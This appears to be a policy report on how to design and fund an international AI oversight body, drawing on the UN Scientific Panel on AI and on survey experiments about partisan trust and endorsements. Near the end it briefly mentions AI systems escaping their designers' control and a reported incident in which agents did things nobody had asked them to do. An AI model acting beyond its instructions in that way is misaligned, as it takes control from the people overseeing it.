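The licensing body is much more exposed to partisan conflict. Every refusal would harm a company with money, employees and political allies, and a politician could present it as foreigners holding back the country. A body that only verifies declarations would face such a dispute only when it reported a false one. A treaty giving foreigners a say over American companies would also need many Republican votes in the Senate.

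The argument for licensing is that verification alone can't stop a developer from going ahead with a training run. If inspectors correctly reported that a developer had skipped its safety tests but the body failed to stop the run, people would reasonably judge that the body had performed poorly. Someone who thinks that one bad training run could do irreversible harm should give this argument a lot of weight. The polls don't count against licensing, since most people prefer safety to innovation when they have to choose.

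A founder could split the powers between the international body and its members. The body would verify compliance, and each member would promise to pass a law that stops any training run on its territory that inspectors find undeclared or untested. A national agency, which voters can hold to account through elections, would then decide whether to forbid a run. A government could still refuse to act, but it would have to do so despite a published finding, and other members could respond by restricting the developer's models in their own markets.

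The split version is the most promising of the three for a body that needs the United States as a member under presidents of both parties. The evidence for that is indirect, consisting of polls that named no body, Senate votes from the 1990s and the administration's own distinction between dialogue and governance. Opponents would probably argue, as Kratsios's word "drift" suggests, that inspection is only the start. Founders can answer this in the treaty by requiring each member to ratify any new power separately, as the ozone treaty does for new groups of chemicals. The drawback is that the body will be slow to obtain the powers it needs if the danger grows quickly.

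## Choosing the members, who appoints them and who pays

The founders of an AI body that only checks facts still have to decide how its members are chosen, how they settle disagreements and who funds them, and critics can attack each of these decisions as partisan. The UN scientific panel on AI is a useful case because its negotiators went through several designs in 2025 before the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 that August.

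### Who nominates

Anyone could apply to join the UN panel. According to the United Nations, the call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Secretary-General Guterres recommended 40 people, about one for every 65 applications. The resolution required him to give "due consideration" to people whom governments had nominated, but reserved no places for them.

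An open call lets in experts whom their own governments would never choose. Maria Ressa, the journalist whom the panel elected as co-chair with Yoshua Bengio, faced repeated criminal charges in the Philippines under President Rodrigo Duterte, whose government would hardly have nominated her. But officials then have to cut thousands of names to forty. In its public account, the UN lists the criteria (expertise, discipline, region, gender and level of development) but does not explain how officials weighed them. Outsiders therefore have little evidence to answer a hostile politician who alleges favouritism.

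The best argument for government nominations is that governments are more likely to use findings from people they chose. The bloc of developing countries wanted a larger role in nominations and a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration. Richer states opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

However, experts nominated by governments can appear to represent those governments. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that Ukraine had "serious reservations" about the expert nominated by Russia. Ukraine's delegate alleged that the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank.

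A selection committee could stand between applicants and governments. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* proposed one in February 2025. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes a May draft that gave the committee 20 members, ten elected by governments and ten appointed by the secretary-general. Negotiators dropped the committee, perhaps because governments would have competed for seats on it. A committee still seems better than leaving the choice to one official's staff, provided it publishes its reasons for each selection.

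### Who appoints

CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes a March 2025 plan in which the secretary-general would appoint 20 experts and the General Assembly would elect a separate advisory committee of 40. In the final version, the secretary-general recommends a single list of 40 people and the Assembly appoints them.

The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States had asked for the recorded vote. Newsday reports that Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

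Less than six months earlier, the United States had let the founding resolution pass without a vote. It was willing to object that day. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows that it demanded a vote on an unrelated text at the same meeting and was the only country to oppose that text. A government's silence when a body is founded is therefore weak evidence that it will support the body later.

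Voting on the whole list protects individual scientists, because a government cannot remove one whose work it dislikes. But a government that objects to one person has to accept or reject all forty. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, and it could express that only by abstaining.

Appointments matter to the public because people judge experts partly by the politician they serve under. *Politics of Food*, a University of Warwick working paper by Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), used a real dispute to test this. Under President Trump, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed farmers to spray citrus trees with antibiotics to fight a crop disease. Opponents challenged the policy in court, and under President Biden the agency defended it with the same scientific evidence. The researchers could therefore truthfully attribute the same argument to either president.

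The participants were 5,566 Americans, all Democrats. Two-fifths read about the possible risks of spraying and then the EPA's defence of it under Trump. Another two-fifths read the same text with Biden's name and photograph. The remaining fifth, a control group, read only background on the disease and the spraying.

| Result | Biden version | Trump version | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted spraying to stay legal | 28.6% | 21.1% | 46.9% |
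| Share of a $1 bonus given to a group that opposes spraying | 34.3% | 39.4% | n/a |
| Average value placed on an $8 gift card for orange juice | $1.61 | $1.69 | $1.64 |

Trump's name cut support for the policy by 7.5 points, or about a quarter, and lowered trust in the EPA's evaluation. The effect was similar whether the text named the EPA or only a "relevant regulatory agency", so it did not depend on the EPA's reputation. The differences in what people would pay for orange juice were small and could be due to chance. Reading about the risks lowered support more than which president was named, since even with Biden's name attached, support was 18 points lower than in the control group.

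The sample contained no Republicans because the survey platform had too few, so the experiment cannot show whether they would react the same way to Biden. Clark's US studies suggest that partisan signals affect both sides, though not equally.

The CDC shows how large the change can be outside an experiment. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health poll that recorded the collapse in Democrats' trust in its health recommendations under Trump's appointees also covered other groups:

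| Group | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 92% | 34% | −58 |
| Independents | 77% | 47% | −30 |
| Republicans | 63% | 67% | +4 |
| All adults | 77% | 50% | −27 |

Under the new leaders, trust barely rose among Republicans and fell sharply among Democrats. Democrats' trust had been 29 points higher than Republicans' and became 33 points lower. The leaders also changed the CDC's advice, which may explain some of the shift, so the poll is weaker evidence than the Warwick experiment. Sixty percent of adults said the federal health agencies had made too many decisions without following standard processes. Trust in state health departments, which Trump's appointees do not run, also fell, from 80% to 66%, so some of the distrust may have spread to them.

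Neither study concerns an international body, but both suggest that the founders of one should not let a single government or election decide who runs it. Staggering appointments would help. All forty terms on the UN panel end on 11 February 2029, three weeks after the next American president takes office, so if the panel continues, every seat will come up for replacement at once. Founders could instead replace 13 or 14 members each year, so that no single vote, secretary-general or president shapes the entire panel.

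### What balance to require

The resolution requires members to be balanced by region and sex, and to come from a range of disciplines and from countries at different levels of development. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. A June 2025 General Assembly draft did not include the limit of two, so negotiators added it late.

The member list in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers 37 countries. Only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. The list includes 19 women and 21 men.

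Limits on nationality are easy to check, but they are a poor guide to who has influence over a member. Four of the panel's forty members have their main jobs at large American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Since only two members are listed as American, at least two of those four must come from other countries. A Republican worried about foreign control and a left-wing critic worried about corporate control would therefore judge the panel's balance differently.

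Balance by country also did not secure a government's support. The United States voted against a panel that included two Americans.

None of the UN's criteria concerns political views, but people do notice such views. *Citizen perceptions of ideological bias in public service institutions* (van Elsas, Sipma and Meijers, 2025) reports a spring 2022 survey in Germany, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom. People placed six professions on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), with 5 as neutral. For most professions, about half of the respondents saw some bias.

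People tended to see these professions as leaning against them. On an eleven-point scale, left-wing respondents placed the professions 0.23 points further right than centrists did, and right-wing respondents placed them 0.17 points further left. These shifts were small, though larger among people with a strong interest in politics. They did not appear among people with no interest, or in Poland.

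Scientists were an exception, with about 61% of respondents calling them neutral, the highest share for any of the six professions. People on each side also tended to think that scientists shared their own views. This is encouraging for an expert panel if the public sees its members as scientists. Respondents on both sides saw civil servants as leaning toward the opposing side, so a panel that people mistake for a group of UN officials could lose this advantage. Right-wing and centrist respondents placed journalists further to the left than left-wing respondents did. Choosing a journalist such as Ressa as co-chair may therefore reduce the panel's support on the right, whatever her merits.

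Political balance would not remove every perception of bias. People with less education or lower incomes saw more bias among scientists, judges and civil servants, perhaps because few people like them hold those jobs. The researchers measured where people placed each profession politically, not whether they trusted it, so the study does not show how much a perceived lean reduces trust.

### Whether to reserve seats by ideology

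If people suspect that a panel leans against them, its founders could guarantee seats to each side. The evidence on congruence and research on judges both give this some support. Van Elsas and colleagues cite studies in which judges with different political backgrounds reached different decisions, which led some scholars to call for ideologically balanced courts. A mixed panel may also catch errors that a one-sided panel would miss, which is a reason to want a range of views even if the public never hears about the mix.

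Reserving seats would imply to the public that members' politics affect their findings. Clark's respondents distrusted Congress although they saw its staff as balanced. The neutrality programme for the fictional economists, which included politically representative review panels, did not reliably raise trust either. But the programme combined several measures, so its results cannot show what balanced panels would do alone.

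Dividing seats between parties can cause deadlock, as the US Federal Election Commission shows. No more than three of its six members may belong to one party, and it needs four votes to act, so a party-line split stops it from enforcing the law. Both parties are represented, but critics can say that the commission gets little done.

Reserving seats by political view would cause further trouble in an international body. Left and right mean different things in Indonesia and the United States, and someone would have to decide whether a candidate counted as conservative. Scientists who had never made their politics public would have to declare them or give up the seat. A party could also disown the member meant to represent it after an unwelcome finding.

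Founders would do better to seek a range of views on AI itself. The panel could include people who expect rapid progress and people who doubt it, along with experts on catastrophic risks and on present harms. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complain that the July report emphasizes advanced AI and catastrophic risk, which they say matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but object that readers cannot tell how the panel chose its priorities. A selection committee can correct such an imbalance without asking candidates how they vote.

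No experiment seems to have tested reserved seats directly, but one would be cheap. Researchers could describe the same invented AI panel to four randomly assigned groups. One group would read nothing about the panel's members, another that a committee chose them for expertise, a third that they held a wide range of views on AI, and a fourth that half were left-wing and half right-wing. If only the fourth description raised confidence in the panel among both left-wing and right-wing participants, the advice here would be wrong.

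### How members settle disagreements

Resolution 79/325 does not specify how the UN panel should adopt its rules of procedure or vote. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. A plenary of all member states adopts the rules of the climate panel and its biodiversity counterpart. The expert panel created by the European Union's AI Act adopts its procedures by a simple majority of its members, but only on a proposal from the secretariat and with its agreement (European Union, 2025).

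Letting the experts set the rules keeps governments from setting them, but the public may not know what counts as a "finding". After the appointment vote, Britain's delegate urged the members to agree on how they would write reports and handle differences of opinion, and to publish what they decided. The panel's July report describes a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues object that the report gives no threshold for consensus and no account of minority views.

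If the forty members adopted a two-thirds voting rule, a finding would need 27 votes, so any 14 members could block it.

| Rule | Votes needed out of 40 | Members who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 21 | 20 |
| Two-thirds | 27 | 14 |
| Three-quarters | 30 | 11 |
| Unanimity | 40 | 1 |

A two-thirds rule protects a large minority. Under a simple majority, 21 members could declare that AI will destroy more jobs than it creates while 19 disagreed, and critics could call the finding arbitrary. The rule also makes it harder for a small group to block a finding. If the four members from technology firms wanted to block one about their employers, they would need ten allies, whereas under unanimity any one of them could block it alone.

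By the UN's regional voting groups, 15 members come from the Western group, ten from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. Blocking a finding takes 14 votes, so the Western members could do it by themselves, while the African, Latin American and Caribbean members together have only 12 votes. Members serve as individuals and may never vote by region, but a government that feels excluded can easily make this calculation.

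The two-thirds rule causes a problem when 26 members think the evidence shows a serious danger and 14 do not. The panel would then have no finding, and a newspaper might report that it had found no danger. The 14 could also offer their votes in exchange for weaker wording elsewhere. Founders can reduce both problems by requiring the panel to publish any statement that wins a simple majority but falls short of two-thirds, along with the vote and the minority's reasons. Readers would then see that the panel was divided. Opponents would quote the minority, but they could also do that from an anonymous leak.

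Founders also need to specify whether two-thirds means two-thirds of all members or only of those voting. The Assembly normally counts only yes and no votes, and on that basis 117 to 2 is overwhelming. But if the appointments had required two-thirds of all 193 UN members, or 129 votes, the list would have failed by 12. On the expert panel, a rule based on all forty members would make every absence count as a vote against, while a rule based on those voting could let a few members decide for the whole panel. A sensible compromise is to count only the votes cast but require at least 30 members to vote, so that a finding always has at least 20 supporters.

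### Which procedures raise confidence

The public will seldom read voting rules, but people respond to simple facts about how a body works. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States between September and November 2016. Respondents separately rated their confidence in the UN's work on military conflict, the UN's work on climate change, and the IMF, from 0 to 10. All except a control group first read one sentence, beginning "As you may have heard", that attributed a good quality to the organization.

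| What the sentence told people | Rise in confidence, in points |
|---|---|
| The organization's actions strengthen democracy in the countries affected | 0.53 |
| It responds on time | 0.46 |
| It holds its meetings in public | 0.43 |
| Its actions benefit everyone equally | 0.38 |
| Its actions are effective | 0.37 |
| All countries have an equal say | 0.26 |

All six effects were statistically significant. Each has a margin of error of about 0.2 points, so the order of the rows is only approximate. Still, telling people that countries have an equal say did not raise confidence more than telling them that the organization is prompt or open. A founder who gives every government a veto, and makes the body slow and secretive as a result, may be giving up qualities that voters value at least as much as an equal say.

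Five of the six sentences raised confidence in the IMF, but only the two about democracy raised confidence in the UN's work on conflict. None had a significant effect on confidence in the UN's work on climate change. The researchers offer several explanations, with different implications for AI. If people respond more to information about organizations they hardly know, good procedures should raise confidence in a new AI body. If they care about procedure mainly when a body has real power, as the IMF does, the same procedures would do little for an advisory panel and more for an inspectorate.

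The experiment also praised the procedures to people without presenting any opposing view. In practice, an opponent would claim that the meetings were a show or that the equal say was a sham. The experiment measured average confidence, so it does not show whether good procedures reduce a partisan gap or just raise confidence on both sides. The case that public meetings and prompt reports raise confidence in general is fairly strong, but it is unproven that they win over the more hostile party.

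### Who approves the reports

Governments approve the climate panel's reports, which makes it easier for them to delete findings but harder to disown the ones that remain. The UN panel on AI approves its own reports, which is quicker, but governments lose nothing by ignoring them.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a compromise in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, written at Oxford while the drafts were circulating. Independent experts would write the annual report, and a council of 40 governments would approve it, by a two-thirds vote if it could not reach consensus. The council would also need a two-thirds vote to change the experts' wording, and any government that disagreed could add a footnote.

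The numbers are the same as for a panel of forty experts, but here a blocking minority can defend the science. A government that wanted to remove a sentence would need 27 votes, so 14 governments could keep it in. This corrects much of what went wrong in Berlin in 2014, when a few objections were enough to remove figures from a climate summary. But the same 14 governments could refuse to approve the whole report and demand changes in exchange for their votes. Founders could prevent such a refusal from blocking the report by having the experts' text published automatically after, say, 60 days, even without the council's approval.

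Morse and colleagues argue that governments' support for a report would increase its publicity and its effect on policy. This is plausible, since few voters heard the WHO's advice on travel bans. But richer states would not accept such a council, and the final text also omitted the May draft's plenary of governments.

The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures* gave the chair final authority over the first International AI Safety Report, with an expert panel to advise. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (an organization of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser for the second edition, while the independent experts kept full control of the content. A single chair can resolve disputes quickly and take responsibility for the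 result, but critics need to discredit only one person. That makes this model a poor choice for a body that expects partisan attacks.

For an assessment panel, approval by the experts under a published voting rule seems the best of these options. A body that verifies or sets standards needs governments' consent to its rules, so a council makes more sense there, as long as it cannot edit inspectors' findings.

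### Who pays

The founding resolution asks the secretary-general to support the panel "within existing resources" and encourages governments, companies, foundations and others to contribute voluntarily, with each contribution made public. At a press conference, a South African journalist told Guterres that the UN had no such resources and might run out of money in July. Guterres replied that there would be many ways to find funding for work of global interest, according to a UN transcript.

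The donors named so far are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American foundation. Tucker and colleagues point out that the July report gives no amounts or conditions and does not distinguish money from in-kind support. They call this a lack of transparency, not evidence of capture.

Critics could use each donor's record against the panel. Spain helped lead the negotiations that created the panel and offered to host its first meeting in person. The foundation's money comes from Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, who gave to a campaign group opposed to Trump in 2016. That donation is not evidence about the panel's science, but a Republican politician could attack the panel over it in a speech. The outlet that published Tucker's criticism has also received Omidyar grants, as its editors disclosed.

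Compulsory dues from member states would spread the cost and avoid the appearance that a few friendly funders control the body. But dues fail when a large member stops paying, and they leave the budget exposed to whichever member's legislature is most hostile to the body. The WHO received both dues and voluntary contributions, and it lost a large amount of each when the United States left.

Companies could pay through a levy on the largest training runs, which, unlike a gift, they could not withdraw after a bad report. The US Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies fees since 1992, and the money helped it review new drugs faster. Critics argue that the agency came to treat the companies as customers. An AI body funded this way would attract the same complaint from the left, and the right might call the levy a global tax.

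A pooled fund with a cap on each donor is probably the safest arrangement for a small panel. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooled or ring-fenced money, so that no government's contribution pays for a particular report. If no donor could supply more than 10% of the budget, the panel would need at least ten donors and could keep operating if any one of them withdrew. Founders should look for donors that disagree with one another, including governments of the left and right, and ask for pledges that outlast an election. A cap makes fundraising harder, and a panel that took two years to find its tenth donor would publish nothing in the meantime.

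Money also pays for staff, who can influence a report by choosing what busy experts see. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the governments that created the panel did not want to leave staff support to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and asked for help from across the UN. The office nonetheless coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies. The United Nations says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. But the office also has its own policy agenda on AI, so founders of a new body should let the experts hire and dismiss their senior staff.

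### How to handle conflicts of interest

Candidates for the UN panel must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The June 2025 draft only encouraged this. The final text does not require the UN to publish the disclosures, and the July report contained no individual declarations, so outsiders cannot check what any member declared, including the four from technology firms.

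Morse and colleagues would have gone further and excluded from the main expert committee anyone with a current job in industry or government, or with significant income from either. Former employees could still serve. Companies would have their own advisory council, and each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties. The exclusion addresses the concerns of critics on the left who fear corporate capture, and part of the conservative complaint about officials. But industry funds much of AI research, and the people who know the most capable models best usually work for the firms that build them, so a strict ban could leave the panel poorly informed.

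If founders admit people with conflicts of interest, they should at least require disclosure. Tucker and colleagues describe how existing bodies differ in how much they reveal. The European Medicines Agency puts experts' declarations in a searchable public database. The WHO discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports, while the IPCC keeps individual forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. Public declarations let critics check for themselves, but they may also provide material for personal attacks and deter experts who value their privacy.

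Disclosure also leaves the conflict in place, because a member who declares a salary from a developer can still vote on a finding about that developer's model. Recusal prevents this by keeping the member out of the discussion and the vote. If all four members from technology firms recused themselves from a finding, 36 would remain, and a two-thirds majority would fall from 27 votes to 24. The panel could still draw on what those members know if they gave written evidence and the panel published it.

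The rule has to cover governments as well as companies. Ukraine's complaint about the Russian nominee and the left's complaint about company employees both allege that someone else pays a supposedly independent expert. A standing committee that applied the same test to ties with a state bank, a ministry or a technology firm would be harder to accuse of taking sides. It should decide on recusals before the panel drafts a finding, because a recusal announced afterwards looks like a way to change the result.

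## Public statements, endorsements and responding to attacks

Once a body starts to publish, people judge it by what its members and staff say and by which politicians praise or attack it. Founders control only some of this, but most of the damage in the experiments below came from choices a body can make for itself.

### Taking sides in an election

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested how news of the endorsement affected trust in the journal. The study surveyed 4,260 American adults online in July and August 2021. Half read a summary of the editorial with a screenshot and a link, and the other half read a message in the same format about the journal's new visual design. Zhang analysed responses from the 3,885 participants who preferred either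 Biden or Donald Trump.

| Outcome | Effect on Trump supporters | Effect on Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 standard deviations | +0.11 |
| Trust that *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | No reliable change |
| Trust that American scientists are well informed | −0.13 | No reliable change |
| Trust that American scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | No reliable change |
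| Share who asked for a *Nature* article on vaccines | Fell from 37% to 23% | No reliable change |

Trump supporters already thought *Nature* less well informed than Biden supporters did, by 0.39 standard deviations. The journal's endorsement of Biden widened that gap to 1.35 standard deviations.

The last row matters most for an AI body because it records a choice, not just an opinion. Zhang offered participants easy-to-read articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants, from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic (an American hospital group) or news sites. The Delta variant was spreading fast at the time, so people had a practical reason to want good information. Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement were 38% less likely to ask for the *Nature* article.

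The endorsement also failed to achieve its writers' goal, as it had no reliable effect on whether people thought Biden or Trump would handle the pandemic better or make better use of science.

Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had endorsed someone. If the same is true of other institutions, a body with a reputation for neutrality would lose more trust from one partisan act than a body that people already consider political. It would also struggle to recover, given how little Clark's team achieved when they tried to make real institutions seem less political.

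Zhang's participants read a single message once, so the study did not measure how long the loss lasted or how many voters heard of the endorsement. Zhang tested only an endorsement, and contrasts it with an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, in which climate scientists who argued for particular policies lost little or no credibility. Neither study tested the intermediate case of a journal criticizing a leader's record without telling readers how to vote.

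### Borrowing credibility from politicians

An international body might instead ask politicians to endorse it or its advice. The best evidence on such endorsements comes from COVID-19 vaccines.

For *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, Pink and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans in spring 2021 and showed each of them an endorsement of the vaccine by Republican leaders, an endorsement by Democratic leaders, or neutral material. Those who saw the Republican endorsement reported vaccination intentions 5.7% higher than the control group and 7.0% higher than those who saw the Democratic endorsement. The effect seems to have worked through what participants thought Republican politicians wanted them to do. Those who saw the Democratic endorsement also became less willing to encourage others to get vaccinated.

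That experiment included only Republicans, so it could not show how a Republican endorsement affects Democrats. Wallace and Wegener (2023) included both parties in *A test of vaccine endorsement by political in- versus out-group sources*. On 15 March 2021 they asked unvaccinated Americans to imagine a pro-vaccine message from Trump, Barack Obama, the government scientist Anthony Fauci or an unnamed source, and they analysed the answers of 500. Compared with the message from an unnamed source, Trump's raised Republicans' intentions to get vaccinated and lowered Democrats'. Obama's made little difference, probably because Democratic leaders had already endorsed the vaccine so often. On a nine-point scale, Democrats' intentions were about one point lower after Trump's message than after Obama's, and Republicans' were about one point higher.

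Wallace and Wegener also asked what people thought of each speaker. Liking the speaker helped explain the effect in both parties, and seeing the speaker as unbiased helped explain it among Republicans. Perceived expertise did not help explain it. This suggests that a politician voters like could do more for an AI body than one who understands AI.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how much Trump's endorsement affects Republicans' willingness to get vaccinated. Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, showed videos to 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Those who watched Trump endorse the vaccine were 85% more likely than a control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked if they would get it. However, *Assessing the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccine lotteries* cites earlier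 work in which neither Trump's endorsement nor the WHO's changed Republicans' intentions.

### When a joint endorsement helps

If an endorsement from one party's leader pleases one side and repels the other, a founder may hope that two endorsers, one from each party, will please both. Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues came closest to testing this in *Endorsements vs. information* (2025), which reports ten experiments with 85,191 Americans between 2020 and 2022. In October 2020, before any Covid-19 vaccine was available, they described a safe and effective one to 14,946 people and randomly varied who endorsed it. Without an endorser, about 65% said they were likely to get it.

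The *Online Appendix for Endorsements vs. Information* (2025) gives the results by strength of party attachment. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with no endorser.

| Endorser, October 2020 | Everyone | Strong Democrats | Strong Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | −9.2 | −27.2 | +14.7 |
| Fauci | +5.5 | +6.9 | +0.8 |
| Trump and Fauci together | −3.5 | −10.3 | +4.8 |

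Trump's endorsement reduced willingness among strong Democrats far more than it increased willingness among strong Republicans. With these figures, it would raise the total number of willing people only if it reached nearly two strong Republicans for every strong Democrat. A targeted message could do that, but a statement by an international body reaches both groups.

Adding Fauci removed most of the harm. The average effect of the pair was too small to distinguish from zero, though strong Democrats were still less willing than if they had read no endorsement. Fauci alone did better than the pair, but the text people read credited him "and other scientific sources", so some of his advantage may have come from those sources.

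This experiment paired a politician with a scientist, not leaders of opposing parties. Wallace and Wegener suggest using endorsers from both parties, but they tested their speakers one at a time. A joint Republican and Democratic endorsement of an international body is therefore a reasonable idea, but none of these studies tested it.

Timing also seems to matter. When Baxter-King and colleagues repeated the test in spring 2021 with 7,249 people who were still unvaccinated, none of the eight endorsements raised intentions to get vaccinated. Obama's endorsement lowered them by 10.9 points and Biden's by 9.7, while the basketball star LeBron James's made no reliable difference. The two rounds are not directly comparable, because most willing people had already been vaccinated by then and the second round reached a more resistant group.

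Plain guidance and information did better. In June 2021, telling people that the CDC recommended a mask rule raised support for it by six points, with no difference between the parties. In late 2022, a warning about a winter surge and a reminder of what boosters do raised adults' intentions to get a booster by 8.3 points and parents' intentions to get one for their children by 16.2 points. Three other experiments had no reliable effect, but none of the five moved the parties in opposite directions. The researchers could not always rule out modest party differences, and they measured what people intended to do, not what they did.

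Putting these results together, a joint endorsement is most likely to help when:

- one party's supporters have heard little from their own leaders on the subject;
- the endorsers come from both parties and appear together from the start, before either side has taken a position;
- they vouch for something narrow, such as the fairness of a testing method, and leave the body's wider aims alone.

If a body cannot get politicians from both sides to endorse its findings, it should probably publish them without any political endorsement. An endorsement from only the governing party would tie the body's reputation to that party's.

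### Answering an attack

Dellmuth and Tallberg's experiment in 2015 showed that an international organization's praise of itself does little for confidence in it. But Ghassim (2024), in *Effects of Self-Legitimation and Delegitimation on Public Attitudes toward International Organizations*, gives a body under attack a reason to respond. The paper's survey experiments, run in 2021, included more than 32,000 people in ten countries, from Australia and France to Kenya and Indonesia. They covered the UN, the World Bank and the WHO, and tested the effects of criticism by governments and protests by citizens, and of public statements and institutional reforms in response.

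The attacks had limited effects, which varied by organization. Statements and reforms did not raise support on their own, but they generally cancelled out the effect of an attack. So an organization can limit the damage from criticism by responding to it, but gains little from promoting itself otherwise.

The ten countries did not include the United States, where parties are further apart on international organizations than in many other places. An average across the public also cannot show whether the attacker's own supporters, the people a body risks losing in a partisan dispute, accept the reply.

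Reforms raise a different problem, because people have to hear about and believe them. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2022), in *Effects of Institutional Legitimation in International Organizations on Popular Legitimacy*, estimated which features of an organization would be worth changing by asking 2,048 Americans and 2,044 Germans in May 2019 to rate invented organizations on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Change in the organization | Effect on confidence, US | Effect on confidence, Germany |
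|---|---|---|
| Citizens have a say, instead of only powerful countries | +0.55 | +0.63 |
| Information on decisions is public, instead of confidential | +0.46 | +0.46 |
| Decisions benefit all countries equally, instead of some more than others | +0.32 | +0.37 |
| It solves most important problems, instead of few | +0.29 | +0.39 |
| It has extensive power over members, instead of limited power | −0.22 | −0.18 |

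Openness is the easiest feature on this list for a technical body to adopt, and it has one of the largest effects on confidence. Giving an organization "extensive" power reduced confidence, but giving it "some" power did not. Predicted confidence rose from 3.3 to 5.0 in the United States and from 3.2 to 4.9 in Germany between the least and most attractive combinations of features. But these organizations were invented and nobody had attacked them, so the results show which designs people like, not whether a reform wins back people who have already lost confidence. The main estimates also leave out inattentive respondents, who made up about a third of the American sample and nearly half of the German one.

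Reform may come too late to build trust once a subject has become partisan. In the experiment that tested messages praising the UN and the IMF, no message reliably raised confidence in the UN's work on climate change, and Stockholm University's *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations* attributes trust in climate bodies to people's political beliefs. An AI body should therefore open its procedures while few people have an opinion of it, rather than save openness as a concession to critics.

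When an international body is attacked, outside defenders have an advantage over the body itself, but only if the audience listens to them. *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2020) reports that in the World Values Survey of 2010 to 2014, people had more confidence in environmental and women's groups than in governments, and more in governments than in bodies such as the UN. When Trump and Bolsonaro attacked the WHO in 2020, Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, and Justin Trudeau, then prime minister of Canada, publicly defended it, but American Republicans had little reason to adopt either leader's view of it. A Republican governor or a retired general would have been a better choice for that audience.

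Dellmuth and Tallberg report that international organizations lose a good deal of confidence when they admit mistakes, because people find the admission believable. Their experiment did not test what happens when a critic exposes a concealed mistake, or when an organization admits a mistake and corrects it, so it does not justify hiding errors. Given Ghassim's finding on reforms, the sensible course is to publish the error and the change in procedure on the same day.

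A body can also speak with more authority about others than about itself. Dellmuth and Tallberg cite research showing that international organizations are credible and influential when they assess states. An AI body defending its standing would do better to publish a careful, useful assessment of a model than a page about its own independence.

### How critics received the UN panel's first report

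The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. It covers seven fields, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety, and its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth in AI capabilities. Guterres said that "the world cannot govern what it cannot understand" and presented the report as independent science for every government.

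No pollster appears to have asked the public about the report, so the known reactions so far come from governments and specialists. The American government had already objected to the panel's existence in February. The most detailed criticism after publication came from people who want companies held more accountable. Tucker and colleagues questioned the report's priorities and funding, and Salvaggio questioned its language.

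Salvaggio bases the charge on how official definitions of AI have changed. In 2019 the OECD's definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD removed both phrases in 2023, and the European Union's AI Act restored only the second. The panel's definition contains neither. It describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning objectives or the people who set them. Salvaggio argues that this omission makes AI seem to come from nowhere, and that governments will copy it into their policies. Salvaggio also says the report tends to illustrate harms with language models and benefits with other kinds of AI.

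Salvaggio extends the criticism to Bengio, arguing that his warnings about systems escaping their designers' control work as free advertising for the companies that build them. This part of the criticism is weaker, because a warning can be convenient for a company and still be correct. The panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident described agents doing things that nobody had asked them to do.

The charge about wording is stronger, though Salvaggio acknowledges that the report elsewhere identifies design and deployment decisions, which people make, as the primary drivers of harm. Many officials will read only the definition and miss that passage. Nobody has tested whether the definition changes whom readers blame. A simple experiment could give half the participants the panel's definition and half the OECD's 2019 definition, describe the same accident to both groups, and ask who was at fault.

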